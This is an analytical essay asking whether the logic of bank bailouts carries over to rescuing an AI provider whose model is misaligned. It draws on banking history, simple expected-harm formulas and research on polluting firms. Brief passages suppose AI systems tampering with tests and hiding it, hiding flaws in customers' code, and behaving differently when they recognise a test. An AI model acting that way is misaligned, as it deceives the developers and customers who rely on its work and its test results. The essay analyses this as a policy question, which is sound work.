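# Where the comparison between bank bailouts and rescuing a dangerous AI provider breaks down

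## What a bailout is, and how the comparison with AI providers works

A bailout, or rescue, is public support that keeps a failing organisation operating. The support can be loans, guarantees, new capital, government contracts or a state takeover. Governments have rescued carmakers and insurers, but the vocabulary of bailouts comes from banking, including its best-known phrase, "too big to fail", which describes an institution whose collapse would do so much damage that the state will not allow it.

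Commentators now apply that phrase to companies that sell artificial intelligence. Bhardwaj argues in *If the AI bubble does burst* that the banking crisis of 2008 is a better guide to the AI sector than the dotcom crash. Public services are coming to rely on AI firms much as everyone relies on banks, and taxpayers could end up paying if one got into financial trouble. People can easily extend the same reasoning to a company whose AI system turns out to be dangerous. Whether they should depends on what was wrong with the rescued banks and what the rescuers did about it, both of which are largely matters of bookkeeping.

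### Two ways for a bank to fail

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, chiefly loans. Its liabilities are what it owes to others: deposits, bonds, borrowings from other banks. Capital is the difference between the two, so that by definition

assets = liabilities + capital.

Capital is a source of funds, like a deposit, and the bank has already put it into loans and other assets. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against picturing it as money held in reserve. Unlike a deposit, capital does not have to be repaid. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets and capital both shrink by the value of the loan, but the bank still owes its depositors the same amount. If losses exceed its capital, the bank owes more than its assets are worth and is insolvent.

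Banks charge enough interest to cover the losses they expect. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default, so an interest rate just above 5 per cent brings back the full £100 on average. Capital has to cover unexpected losses, and banks often have little of it. Continental Illinois, the Chicago bank whose near-collapse in 1984 made "too big to fail" famous, ended 1983 with $40.67 billion of assets, $38.84 billion of liabilities and $1.83 billion of capital. These figures come from *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and deals with failed banks. Further losses of about 6 per cent on Continental's loans would have wiped out its capital. Continental was not unusual in this respect. Between 1977 and 1981, capital at the ten largest American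 banks averaged between 3.5 and 4.6 per cent of assets.

A bank can also fail while its assets exceed its debts. Depositors can ask for their money at any time, but mortgages are repaid over decades. If enough depositors ask at once, the bank runs out of cash and of assets it can quickly turn into cash. This inability to pay current claims is called illiquidity, and a bank run is the extreme case.

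In practice, illiquidity and insolvency tend to cause each other. Doubts about a bank's capital start withdrawals, withdrawals force it to sell assets at bad prices, and the losses on those sales reduce its capital. Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, explained in testimony on the 2008 crisis that even a lender who knows the rumours are false may join a run, because few institutions survive having to sell their assets at fire-sale prices and it is safer to leave early. A run can therefore make it hard to tell whether a firm is illiquid or insolvent just when officials most need to know.

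### The forms of rescue

The Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017) describes three ways the FDIC could handle a failing bank in the 1970s and early 1980s: close it and pay off the depositors, subsidise its sale to a healthier bank, or keep it open with public money. About 72 per cent of commercial bank failures between 1970 and 1984 ended in a sale. Regulators kept a bank open when they could not find a buyer.

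The rescue of Continental used most of the available tools. The bank had become the country's largest lender to business, and it had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Illinois law prevented Continental from opening branches, so it had few household depositors and relied on large, short-term funding, much of it from abroad. Around 7 May 1984, creditors began withdrawing that funding, mostly by electronic transfer. The bank lost about 30 per cent of its funding over ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

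Continental first replaced the money it was losing with loans, borrowing $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve by 11 May. Sixteen other banks then put together a $4.5 billion credit line, but the run continued. On 17 May the authorities announced a temporary package: $2 billion in subordinated loans (debt that ranks behind the claims of other creditors), a promise by the Federal Reserve to meet any further need for cash, and an FDIC guarantee of every depositor and general creditor, although the legal limit on deposit insurance was $100,000. The package gave regulators about two months to look for a buyer. They found none, and withdrawals resumed. In July the FDIC agreed to take $4.5 billion of bad loans from the bank, put in $1 billion of new capital, acquired an 80 per cent stake, and removed the senior managers and the board. Shareholders lost nearly everything. The FDIC later estimated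 its own loss at roughly $1.1 billion.

The loans in this package replaced the cash that departing depositors withdrew, and the guarantee removed depositors' reason to leave. Buying the bad loans and adding new equity dealt with the losses. Adding equity so that assets again exceed debts is called recapitalisation. It is the part of a bank rescue that matters most for the comparison with AI, because it acts directly on the insolvency.

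### Why a bank's closure harms other people

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010), a preliminary staff report, gives three overlapping reasons why regulators may judge a firm too important to fail. The firm may be a very large participant in an important market. Other institutions may have lent to or traded with it, so that its default causes them to fail in turn. Or it may hold the same kinds of risk as its peers, so that its failure leads people to doubt them as well.

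All of these worried regulators in 1984. Almost 2,300 smaller banks had funds in Continental. The FDIC counted 66 that had placed more than their entire capital there, and another 113 that had placed between half and all of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that the count overstated the danger because it ignored deposit insurance and what the small banks would recover when Continental's assets were sold. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, replied that he had never claimed all of them would fail. He said they would probably have lost more than $1 billion in total, some would have failed, and a long liquidation would have frozen their money. Regulators also feared for other large banks. A week after the May package, Manufacturers Hanover's share price fell 11 per cent in a day because of rumours about the bank.

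How far the damage would have spread is still uncertain. Federal Reserve History reports that researchers who looked for signs of contagion in other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence. So in the case that made the doctrine famous, officials acted on a vivid description of the harm without a good measure of its size.

At a congressional hearing that September, Comptroller of the Currency C. T. Conover, who supervised the national banks, admitted that regulators had no way to manage the failure of the largest ones. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The FDIC history calls "too big to liquidate" more accurate, since Continental's owners and managers did suffer the consequences of its failure. The Cleveland Fed traces the practice to the 1972 rescue of Detroit's Bank of the Commonwealth. It defines the problem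 as regulators' unwillingness to close a large troubled bank because they believe the short-term costs are too high. Public money usually follows such a refusal, but the definition does not require it.

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, which Bernanke thought made the financial crisis enormously worse. The Federal Reserve then lent to the insurer AIG to prevent a repetition, and the Treasury bought $260 billion of preferred stock in banks under a law passed in October. Bernanke called such support the best of bad alternatives during a crisis, but a source of trouble afterwards. Creditors who expect a rescue stop watching the risks a firm takes, and the firm takes more of them. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Bernanke also doubted that governments could prevent this by promising never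 to rescue anyone again, since few would keep the promise once a rescue looked cheaper than a collapse.

### Company, service and model

A bank's hazard, the condition that produces the harm, lies in its accounts, while the hazard of concern in an AI company lies in the behaviour of what it has built. Developers train an AI model by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its aims line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they had in mind. A misaligned system is an AI system that competently pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a system trained to write software that passes its tests might learn to tamper with the tests and hide the tampering. Because a misaligned system is competent, it may do almost everything its customers ask and earn a great deal of money, whereas a system that simply works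 badly drives customers away.

The worst cases researchers discuss go well beyond tampering. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note that "loss of control" usually refers to a takeover by a sufficiently capable misaligned system. They propose a broader meaning, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in that sense through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. This definition gives reasons both for and against a rescue. A hospital loses some control if its AI system works against its staff, but also if it cannot run its wards the morning after someone switches the system off.

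The phrase "AI provider" runs together three things that a rescuer would need to keep apart.

- The company, or provider, develops the system and runs it for others. It has owners, staff, debts and a balance sheet, and it can go bankrupt or change hands.
- The service is what customers use and depend on: answers, code or decisions, delivered when they ask for them.
- The model is the trained system itself. Physically it is a file of numbers, the model weights, which anyone with access can copy.

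A company, its service and its models can each outlast the others. A company can go bankrupt while a buyer keeps the service going. A service can continue on an older or a rival model. A company can withdraw a model from the public but keep using it internally, and deleting one copy of the weights leaves any other copies intact. "Shutting down the provider" might therefore mean any of several acts, which would harm different people and affect the danger differently.

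Banking law already separates the company from the service to some degree. When the FDIC sells a failed bank, the company ends but customers keep their accounts. Bhardwaj does not make this distinction. He imagines a firm called Eh-Aye that handles a reader's healthcare, children's schooling and personal finances, and concludes that nobody could let it collapse because too much depends on it. But people depend on the service, so his conclusion about the company follows only if no one else can supply that service in time.

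### The comparison as an argument

The case for expecting governments to treat a dangerous AI provider as they treated Continental has four steps.

1. Many people and organisations depend on the institution.
2. Stopping it does them visible and immediate harm.
3. Officials take the blame for that harm.
4. Therefore officials keep the institution running, even when it is itself at fault.

Step 3 has good support from banking. In 1982, after Penn Square's failure, the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office urged Continental's directors to change its management and lending. Isaac recalls that the directors answered that this would be the end of the bank and "you will be to blame". The regulators took no formal action. In an account of the 1984 hearing, R Street, a Washington think tank, says more generally that nobody in authority wants to risk such a crisis on their watch.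 But officials also take blame for rescues, and Continental's met with widespread outrage. Step 3 therefore requires that officials expect more blame for the closure than for the bailout.

The four steps predict what officials will do, but showing that they would be right to do it requires a further premise. Bernanke supplied that premise for banks: a disorderly failure costs the wider economy far more than a rescue does. Much of the disagreement about AI providers is over whether a similar premise holds for them, and the differences between the two cases affect different parts of the argument.

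- If customers can move to another provider or an older model within days, step 1 weakens. They depend on a service, and this company's model is only one way to supply it.
- If the state can take over the company and halt only the dangerous model, step 2 weakens, because some of what customers need keeps running.
- Speed matters to what step 2 leaves out. It covers how soon the harm from stopping arrives, and says nothing about how soon the harm from continuing does, or how long officials have to choose.
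- If the AI system can influence the people deciding its future, the move from step 3 to step 4 is no longer a judgement that officials make on their own. This makes the prediction more likely to come true and gives less reason to trust the decision.
- If a rescue leaves the hazard in place, steps 1 to 3 survive untouched. What falls is Bernanke's further premise, because the cost of the rescue now includes whatever the misaligned system goes on to do.

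The last of these differences most weakens the comparison as a justification for rescuing a dangerous AI provider. It doesn't weaken the comparison as a forecast, so someone who fully accepts the difference may still expect officials to keep a dangerous system running.

### Two crises under one name

A provider's finances and its system's behaviour can go wrong separately. The cases below are imaginary, and one of them is Bhardwaj's.

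| | System safe | System misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider solvent** | A profitable provider loses a data centre to fire. Customers wait two days for the service to return. | A profitable provider discovers that its main model has been hiding flaws in the code it writes for customers. Sales are still rising. |
| **Provider insolvent** | Eh-Aye, on which schools, clinics and households rely, owes more than it is worth and cannot pay its bills. | After the same discovery about hidden flaws, large customers cancel and lenders pull out. The provider asks the government for a loan to keep the service on. |

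Bhardwaj's warning to taxpayers and the talk of a government "backstop" for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both concern an insolvent provider whose system is safe. The bank precedent fits that case fairly well. The provider is short of money, which a bailout can supply, and the arguments are the familiar ones about who should pay and what the rescue would encourage. The harder questions are in the right-hand column, where the system is misaligned.

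The word "bailout" can apply to a solvent provider with a misaligned system, even though the provider needs no loan. The system keeps running because of a decision not to halt it, perhaps supported by a government contract. Bank regulators call this kind of decision forbearance, which means letting a firm continue although it breaches the rules that should close or restrict it. The Cleveland Fed defines the too-big-to-fail problem as an unwillingness to close, which covers forbearance as well as loans.

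If the provider is also insolvent, the money that pays its creditors also pays for the computers that run the misaligned model. A solvent provider could also become insolvent quickly, because news of the misalignment might drive away its customers and lenders, as news of bad loans drove away Continental's depositors. Rival providers that had trained their models in similar ways could then come under suspicion, much as Manufacturers Hanover did, and officials would be deciding what to do about the first company while customers were already asking about the others.

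## What a rescue does to the danger: insolvency and misalignment compared

The argument that money can cure a failing bank but not a misaligned AI system has four premises.

1. A failing bank is dangerous because it is short of money, whether it is insolvent or only illiquid.
2. A bailout supplies money, so a large enough bailout removes the danger.
3. A misaligned system is dangerous because of how its model behaves and what it has access to.
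4. Giving the provider money changes neither of these by itself, and the money keeps the system running.

The claims about banks are close to true by definition. The claim that money does not change a misaligned system is easier to dispute, because a provider could use the money to make the system safer.

### Filling the hole in a bank

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 94, so its capital is 6. Borrowers then default on loans worth 9. The government responds by paying 10 in cash for new shares.

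| | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| After a loss of 9 | 91 | 94 | −3 |
| After an injection of 10 | 101 | 94 | 7 |

An injection of just over 3 would have made the bank solvent, and the rest of the 10 rebuilds its cushion against the next loss. The bad loans are still bad. The old shareholders lost their 6, and the state paid 10 for shares in a bank whose entire capital is now 7, so at least 3 of taxpayers' money went, in effect, to creditors who would otherwise have lost it. But the rescue removed the danger to everyone else, which came from the bank owing more than it had.

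A bank rescue can fall short if officials underestimate the losses or leave reckless managers in charge, and some banks stayed dangerous after receiving help. Even then, more money would eliminate any remaining insolvency, because insolvency is a financial shortfall.

### Stopping a run with a promise

A government can sometimes end a bank run without spending anything. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed this with a mathematical model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, and Diamond (2007) later illustrated the result with numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

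A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the $100 in projects that pay back $2 per dollar if it sees them through, but only $1 if it ends them early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank ends $32 worth of projects to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, enough to pay the other 75 people $1.813 each, so anyone who can wait does better by waiting.

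The same bank fails if its depositors expect it to. At $1.28 each, 79 early withdrawals would total $101.12, more than the bank has. As Bernanke explained, a depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even if she knows the projects are sound. In this example, waiting pays less than withdrawing early once more than about 56 depositors withdraw.

A government guarantee removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw. If they are certain of getting what the bank promised, only the 25 who need cash withdraw, the bank can pay them itself, and the government's promise, in Diamond and Dybvig's words, "will not need to be fulfilled". Depositors believe the promise because a government can raise taxes to honour it, whereas a private insurer would need to hold reserves.

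This result is limited because the projects in the model carry no risk, so the bank can fail only if depositors panic. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged that moral hazard would appear if managers could choose riskier loans unnoticed by outsiders, and they expected deposit insurance to need regulation alongside it. A guarantee also costs money when the bank has real losses. Continental still needed new capital after the FDIC had guaranteed its creditors.

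Money fixes insolvency, and a believable promise of money can stop a run, because people in a run are acting on what they expect others to do. A government could calm an AI provider's lenders in the same way, and might well prevent a needless bankruptcy, but calming the lenders would not change how the provider's model behaves.

### The same money in an AI provider

An AI provider could start with the same balance sheet as the bank, with assets of 100 and debts of 94. As in the earlier example, its main model turns out to have been hiding flaws in customers' code, and the provider's assets fall by 9 as the news spreads. The government then injects 10. Capital drops from 6 to −3 and rises to 7 after the injection, as the bank's did, and an accountant would call the rescue a success.

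The injection of 10 does not change the model weights. Unless someone decides otherwise, the provider spends the money on its usual expenses, which are electricity, rented computers and salaries. It can then run the same model for longer, and perhaps run more copies for more customers.

A formula from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives a rough way to see what the extra running capacity does. Mehta wants regulators to estimate the potential damage from a misaligned model as

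C × A × R,

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. Autonomy covers matters such as which tools the model can use and how long it works unattended. Reach is the share of users and other systems that the model could affect if it were misaligned.

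Suppose a rescued provider uses its new money to win back customers, and the model's reach rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The score doubles even though the model's weights are unchanged. If the provider also lets the model work with less supervision, raising its autonomy from 0.5 to 0.6, the score rises to 2.4 times its original value. Training a larger successor by the same methods would raise C as well.

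The formula is crude, and Mehta presents it as an estimate. A rescue also doesn't have to expand anything. If the provider serves the same customers in the same way, its score doesn't change. But the score doesn't account for time, and even the most cautious bailout gives the provider more of it.

### How long is too long

A simple rule shows why time matters. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let

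- S be the harm from stopping the system now,
- D be the harm if the misaligned system does serious damage,
- p be the chance of that damage in any one month, and
- T be the number of months until a replacement is ready and customers can do without the system.

The chance of getting through all T months without damage is (1 − p)^T. The chance of damage at some point is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^T. Officials who want the lower expected harm should keep the system running only if

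D(1 − (1 − p)^T) < S.

If S = 100, D = 1,000 and p = 1 per cent, running for ten months has an expected harm of about 96, which is less than the harm from stopping. Running for eleven months has an expected harm of about 105, which is more. Stopping becomes the less harmful option after about 10.5 months.

| Monthly chance of damage (p) | Months after which stopping is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 |
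| 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 10.5 |
| 5% | 2 |

A successful bank rescue lowers p. If recapitalisation cuts the monthly chance of a damaging collapse from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the bank can stay open for almost nine years before the rule favours closing it. Injecting money into the AI provider leaves p at 1 per cent and may lengthen T. Suppose customers who feared the provider would close could have moved elsewhere in eight months, for an expected harm of 77. After the rescue they feel no urgency and take two years to move, which raises the expected harm to 214, more than twice the harm from stopping. If the provider has also expanded and D has doubled to 2,000, it can operate for only about five months before the rule favours stopping it.

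S probably won't stay at 100 either. The longer people use a system, the more they build on it and the fewer of them remember how to work without it. Suppose S rises by 4 a month. Officials expect a replacement in ten months, compare 96 with 100, and let the system run. Ten months later, the replacement is late and needs another ten months. S is now 140, so they compare 96 with 140, and the case for continuing looks stronger than before. But over the whole twenty months, the chance of damage is about 18 per cent and the expected harm is 182. If they had known the real timetable at the start, they would have compared 182 with 100 and stopped the system.

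Some of the growth in S is financial. An autumn 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, cites reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. About 80 per cent of that, or some $414 billion, reportedly cannot be cancelled. The article warns that such commitments give a company a strong incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. The worry is plausible, but public money can cover a bill for idle computers. A government that wanted a system off could lower S by paying the provider's suppliers or by paying customers to switch. Paying to keep the service going would instead lengthen T.

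### Harm that nobody can repay

The rule treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100. That is reasonable if someone can cover the loss. Much of the direct loss in a bank failure can be covered because it is a loss of money. The FDIC took a loss on Continental, for example, and depositors kept their savings.

The law on most industrial accidents also assumes that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. The Common Dreams article points out that when a chemical plant explodes, victims can look to liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers themselves warn about. The article concludes that only regulation in advance will work, including legal authority to halt a dangerous activity.

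Losses far smaller than human extinction could still be too large to compensate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, but even he describes literally existential risks as commercially uninsurable.

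If nobody could repair the damage, officials have reason to give it more weight than its average, for example by using a larger D. At D = 10,000, the rule favours stopping after a single month. But the right value of D is hard to determine, and if the harm has no limit, the rule forbids running the system at any p above zero. The same reasoning would forbid many things that people sensibly do.

A ceiling on the total chance of irreparable harm seems more workable. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, a system with a monthly chance of 1 per cent may run for one month, and a system with a monthly chance of 0.1 per cent may run for ten. S doesn't affect this limit, so a system gets no extra time when more people depend on it. That is too strict for some uses. Switching off a system that a hospital relies on could kill patients, so officials would have to compare one irreparable harm with another. The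 ceiling makes more sense where the harm from stopping is mostly lost income and inconvenience, because officials can restart a system they stopped by mistake.

### What bank supervisors have and AI supervisors lack

Everything so far takes p as given, but nobody knows the monthly chance that a particular misaligned system will do serious damage. This uncertainty matters because the running time allowed in the table above falls from almost nine years at p = 0.1 per cent to two months at p = 5 per cent.

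Mehta likes the banking comparison and proposes a warning system for AI modelled on Basel III, the international banking rules that regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis. Those rules require banks with riskier assets to have more capital. Mehta would likewise require more safety testing, independent audits and restrictions for riskier AI systems. He also identifies several places where the comparison fails. AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles last years. The other differences concern what supervisors can measure and what they can do once prevention has failed.

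The most basic difference is that no accounting identity ties the safety of a model to figures in its provider's records. In the bank example, capital of 7 must equal assets of 101 minus debts of 94, and an auditor who doubts the 7 can check the loans one by one.

One substitute Mehta offers is a count of the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access. He provisionally counts an hour of testing with full access to the model's weights and internal workings as one hour, and an hour with only a customer's access as 0.2. Another substitute is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model follows its safety rules under attack and on long tasks. These measures would give a rescuer some information, but Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not always safer and that a model may behave differently when it recognises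 a test.

Bank supervisors' advantage has limits. The identity always holds, but the value of a loan that hasn't been repaid is an estimate. Banks also have some freedom in calculating how risky their assets are, and they have used it to make themselves look safer. As Mehta notes, Basel's response includes a rule that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't come out below 72.5 per cent of the standard one. Still, supervisors know which quantity they want and roughly how to find it, whereas researchers have yet to agree on what quantity to measure in a misaligned model.

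Banks' creditors and trading partners also constantly reassess how risky the banks are, and charge more or leave when they become worried. Mehta sees no equivalent for AI developers. This could partly change if developers sell shares to the public, as Common Dreams reports Anthropic is preparing to do. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a share price would leave out most of the harm a misaligned system might do to other people. A system that wins customers while hiding its faults could even push the price up.

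The most important difference for a rescue is that AI has no lender of last resort. If a bank's safeguards fail, a central bank can still supply as much money as the financial system needs. Depositors believe a government guarantee because the government can create the money that is in short supply. Mehta finds no comparable tool once a misaligned system has spread. By then, no government payment to the provider would affect the copies running elsewhere.

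Mehta anticipates the objection that his scheme offers false assurance. Its measures are estimates built on other estimates, and they could appear as rigorous as bank regulation without the conditions that make bank regulation work. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the Basel tools rather than their exact form, and that regulators should test and correct his measures through exercises. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide this month whether to keep a provider open. To that official, a robustness score of 0.9 would look much like a healthy capital ratio, although nobody has shown that it deserves the same trust.

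### When money does make a system safer

The best reply to the argument so far is that a company short of cash may cut its safety work first. If so, a bailout could lower p by letting the provider restore that work. The best evidence comes from polluting firms.

In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) studied roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt while holding permits to discharge pollutants into public waters. He compared each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners stayed solvent. As bankruptcy approached, the firms became about 50 per cent more likely to exceed their permitted limits. Serious violations, in which a firm discharged at least twice what its permit allowed, rose by about 75 per cent in the two years before bankruptcy. Compliance worsened most at the firms with the least cash. In a preliminary paper, *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, Bellon and Boualam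 (2024) report a similar pattern among oil and gas companies.

Bad management could explain both the money trouble and the pollution. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, therefore studied two events that changed firms' finances for reasons unrelated to their management. One was a temporary tax cut that let American multinationals bring home foreign profits cheaply, and the other was the credit squeeze that began in late 2007, which hurt firms whose debts fell due then. Firms that gained money had fewer spills in the second and third years afterwards, and firms that lost money had more, so money itself probably has an effect. The effect looks small in ordinary years, when a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow went with about 2 per cent fewer spills in the same year and about 3 per cent fewer in the next.

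Ohlrogge cites an exception, a 1989 study by Feinstein that found no rise in safety violations at American nuclear plants as their owners' credit ratings fell, though he adds that regulation imposes its own requirements on those plants.

Cohn and Deryugina also set out a model of when extra money should help. A firm divides its spending between production, K, and prevention, M. Production earns F(K), and the chance of a spill is P(M), which falls as M rises. A spill costs the firm L. If the firm's own cash runs out, it can raise an amount E from outside at an extra cost C(E). A firm that maximises its value spends up to the point where

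F′(K) = −P′(M) × L = 1 + C′(E).

The firm spends on production and prevention until the last dollar of each returns what it costs to raise one more dollar. When outside money is expensive, the firm stops short on both, so extra cash leads it to do more of both. Extra cash does not change prevention spending at a firm that can already afford everything it wants to do. When cash is tight, better business prospects draw money away from prevention, which fits the spill data, where firms with faster-growing sales had more spills. L covers only the firm's own losses, so in the model the firm has no reason to prevent harm that other people will bear.

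Most of this weakens the safety case for a bailout. A profitable provider with a misaligned system is not short of cash, so a subsidy gives it no new reason to spend more on safety. A provider that is short of cash probably sees enormous opportunities for growth, and that is when firms direct money away from prevention. Much of the harm from a misaligned system would also fall on outsiders.

Trout reaches a similar view using a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a firm's care depends on what it thinks might bankrupt it. A firm that mainly fears accident claims may take even more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears poor profits takes too little. Trout thinks most AI start-ups are mainly afraid of falling behind their rivals. They have commercial reasons to fix frequent, visible faults such as invented facts, but preventing rare catastrophes brings in no customers.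 One of his examples is OpenAI, which spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024 and also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. One disbanded team is weak evidence, but it suggests that a shortage of money is not the only reason safety work goes undone.

The earlier rule indicates how much safety work would have to lower p for a bailout to be worthwhile. Suppose a cash shortage had raised p by half, as with Ohlrogge's polluters, and the rescue reverses all of it. Then p falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, and the system can run for about 16 months instead of 10.5. If the gain were only the 3 per cent that Cohn and Deryugina found in ordinary years, the limit would rise from 10.5 months to 10.8. These figures are borrowed and are not estimates for AI, but they show that restoring ordinary diligence can extend the limit by some months, and that a long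 rescue requires something closer to repairing the system itself.

Suppose the money pays for a repair that cuts p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and that the system has to run for two years in total. If the repair takes three months, the expected harm over the two years is about 50, and keeping the system running is clearly better than stopping it. If the repair takes a year, the expected harm is about 124, and stopping is better. The two options break even when the repair takes about nine months.

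A polluter can usually meet such a deadline, because engineers know how to fix a leaking valve. Ohlrogge describes a pulp mill whose new owner carried out the repairs that earlier owners had put off. AI safety work also includes some routine maintenance, such as monitoring and security, and a provider that has cut it for lack of cash could restore it quickly. But according to Trout, many experts think that correcting the aims of more capable systems will take scientific breakthroughs rather than refinements of existing methods, and no budget can guarantee those within nine months.

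So the objection holds when a provider has cut safety work because it lacked cash, the rescuer can make sure that the new money goes to that work, and engineers know how to do it in the time available. An injection of capital alone meets only the first condition, and only sometimes. The firms Ohlrogge studied, by contrast, improved after filing for bankruptcy, which froze their old debts, gave them access to new loans and often put their creditors or new owners in charge. He warns against policies that delay this process, and a bailout meant to avoid bankruptcy may do that. A government that wants the safety work done could also pay for it directly, and most of that work can be done without the model serving customers in the meantime.

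## Bank rescues that left the danger in place

The rescued banks discussed so far received enough capital to cover their losses, or a guarantee that their depositors believed. But governments have often kept insolvent banks open for years without covering their losses, and have given capital to banks that then took more risk. If money regularly fails to fix banks, they may differ less from misaligned AI systems than the argument implies.

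### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits from households and lent the money as home mortgages. The mortgages paid a fixed rate for decades, so when interest rates soared at the start of the 1980s, S&Ls had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 S&Ls with $220 billion of assets were insolvent. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The federal fund that insured their deposits, which was separate from the FDIC, had $6.3 billion.

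Regulators let weak S&Ls stay open by relaxing the capital rules. Between November 1980 and January 1982 they cut the capital that S&Ls needed from 5 to 3 per cent of insured deposits, and they loosened the rules for counting it. An S&L that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and record as an asset the part it had not yet deducted. Takeovers created capital in a similar way. If a healthy S&L took over a failed one that owed depositors $100,000 and owned mortgages worth $80,000, it could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983 the industry had $22 billion of goodwill, equal to 67 per cent of the capital it reported to its regulator.

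The number of insolvent S&Ls depended on the accounting. The figure of 415 does not count goodwill and other intangibles as assets. Under ordinary accounting rules, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found only 222 insolvent S&Ls on the same date and another 916 that were barely solvent.

Officials expected interest rates to fall and the losses to shrink. Rates did fall, and many traditional S&Ls returned to profit in 1983. But insolvent S&Ls still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets, and their owners now had a reason to take risks that could cause new losses.

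### Why an owner with nothing left prefers a losing bet

The bank in the earlier example had assets of 91 and debts of 94 after its borrowers defaulted. This time the government adds no capital, but it lets the bank stay open and keeps insuring its deposits. A developer offers the bank a share in a project with a one-in-four chance of gaining 15 and a three-in-four chance of losing 10, which is an average loss of 3.75.

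| | No bet | Bet wins (25%) | Bet loses (75%) | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's capital | −3 | 12 | −13 | −6.75 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Deposit insurer loses | 3 | 0 | 13 | 9.75 |

The owners get nothing if the bank refuses the bet and then closes, but they get 3 on average if it accepts. They keep any winnings and have nothing more to lose, so they prefer the bet even though it destroys value and more than triples the insurer's expected loss. Economists call this gambling for recovery, or gambling for resurrection.

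Enough new capital makes the owners refuse. In the successful rescue the bank ended with capital of 7. Its shareholders can keep that 7, or take the bet and have 22 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 5.5. More generally, suppose a bank has capital c, and a bet gains W with probability q and otherwise wipes the shareholders out. They prefer the bet if

q(c + W) > c, which means c < qW / (1 − q).

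With these numbers, the capital threshold is 5. An injection of 4 would raise the bank's capital from −3 to 1, making it solvent, but its shareholders would still want the bet. They would stop wanting it only once the injection reached 8, which would bring capital up to the threshold. A rescue that is too small can therefore make a bank solvent and still leave it dangerous.

New laws gave the S&Ls many ways to take risks. Federal laws let them lend developers the full appraised value of a project, and some states removed nearly all limits on what they could buy. Their assets grew by 56 per cent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at commercial banks. Home mortgages and similar loans fell from 78 per cent of their assets in 1981 to 56 per cent in 1986. The S&Ls took in more than $120 billion of new money in 1983 and 1984, much of it by offering above-market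 interest rates, and insured depositors had little reason to ask how it was used. The S&Ls bought into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but according to the FDIC history, high-risk development loans were the most likely main cause of the failures after 1982. When regulators closed Vernon Savings and Loan in Texas in 1987, 96 per cent of its loans were in default.

### What the delay cost

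Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 savings and loan associations failed. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, Curry and Shibut estimate the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry paid $29.1 billion.

Delay may not explain the whole difference between that total and the $25 billion estimate for early 1983. The total includes lenders that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist, and a regional property slump caused some of the losses.

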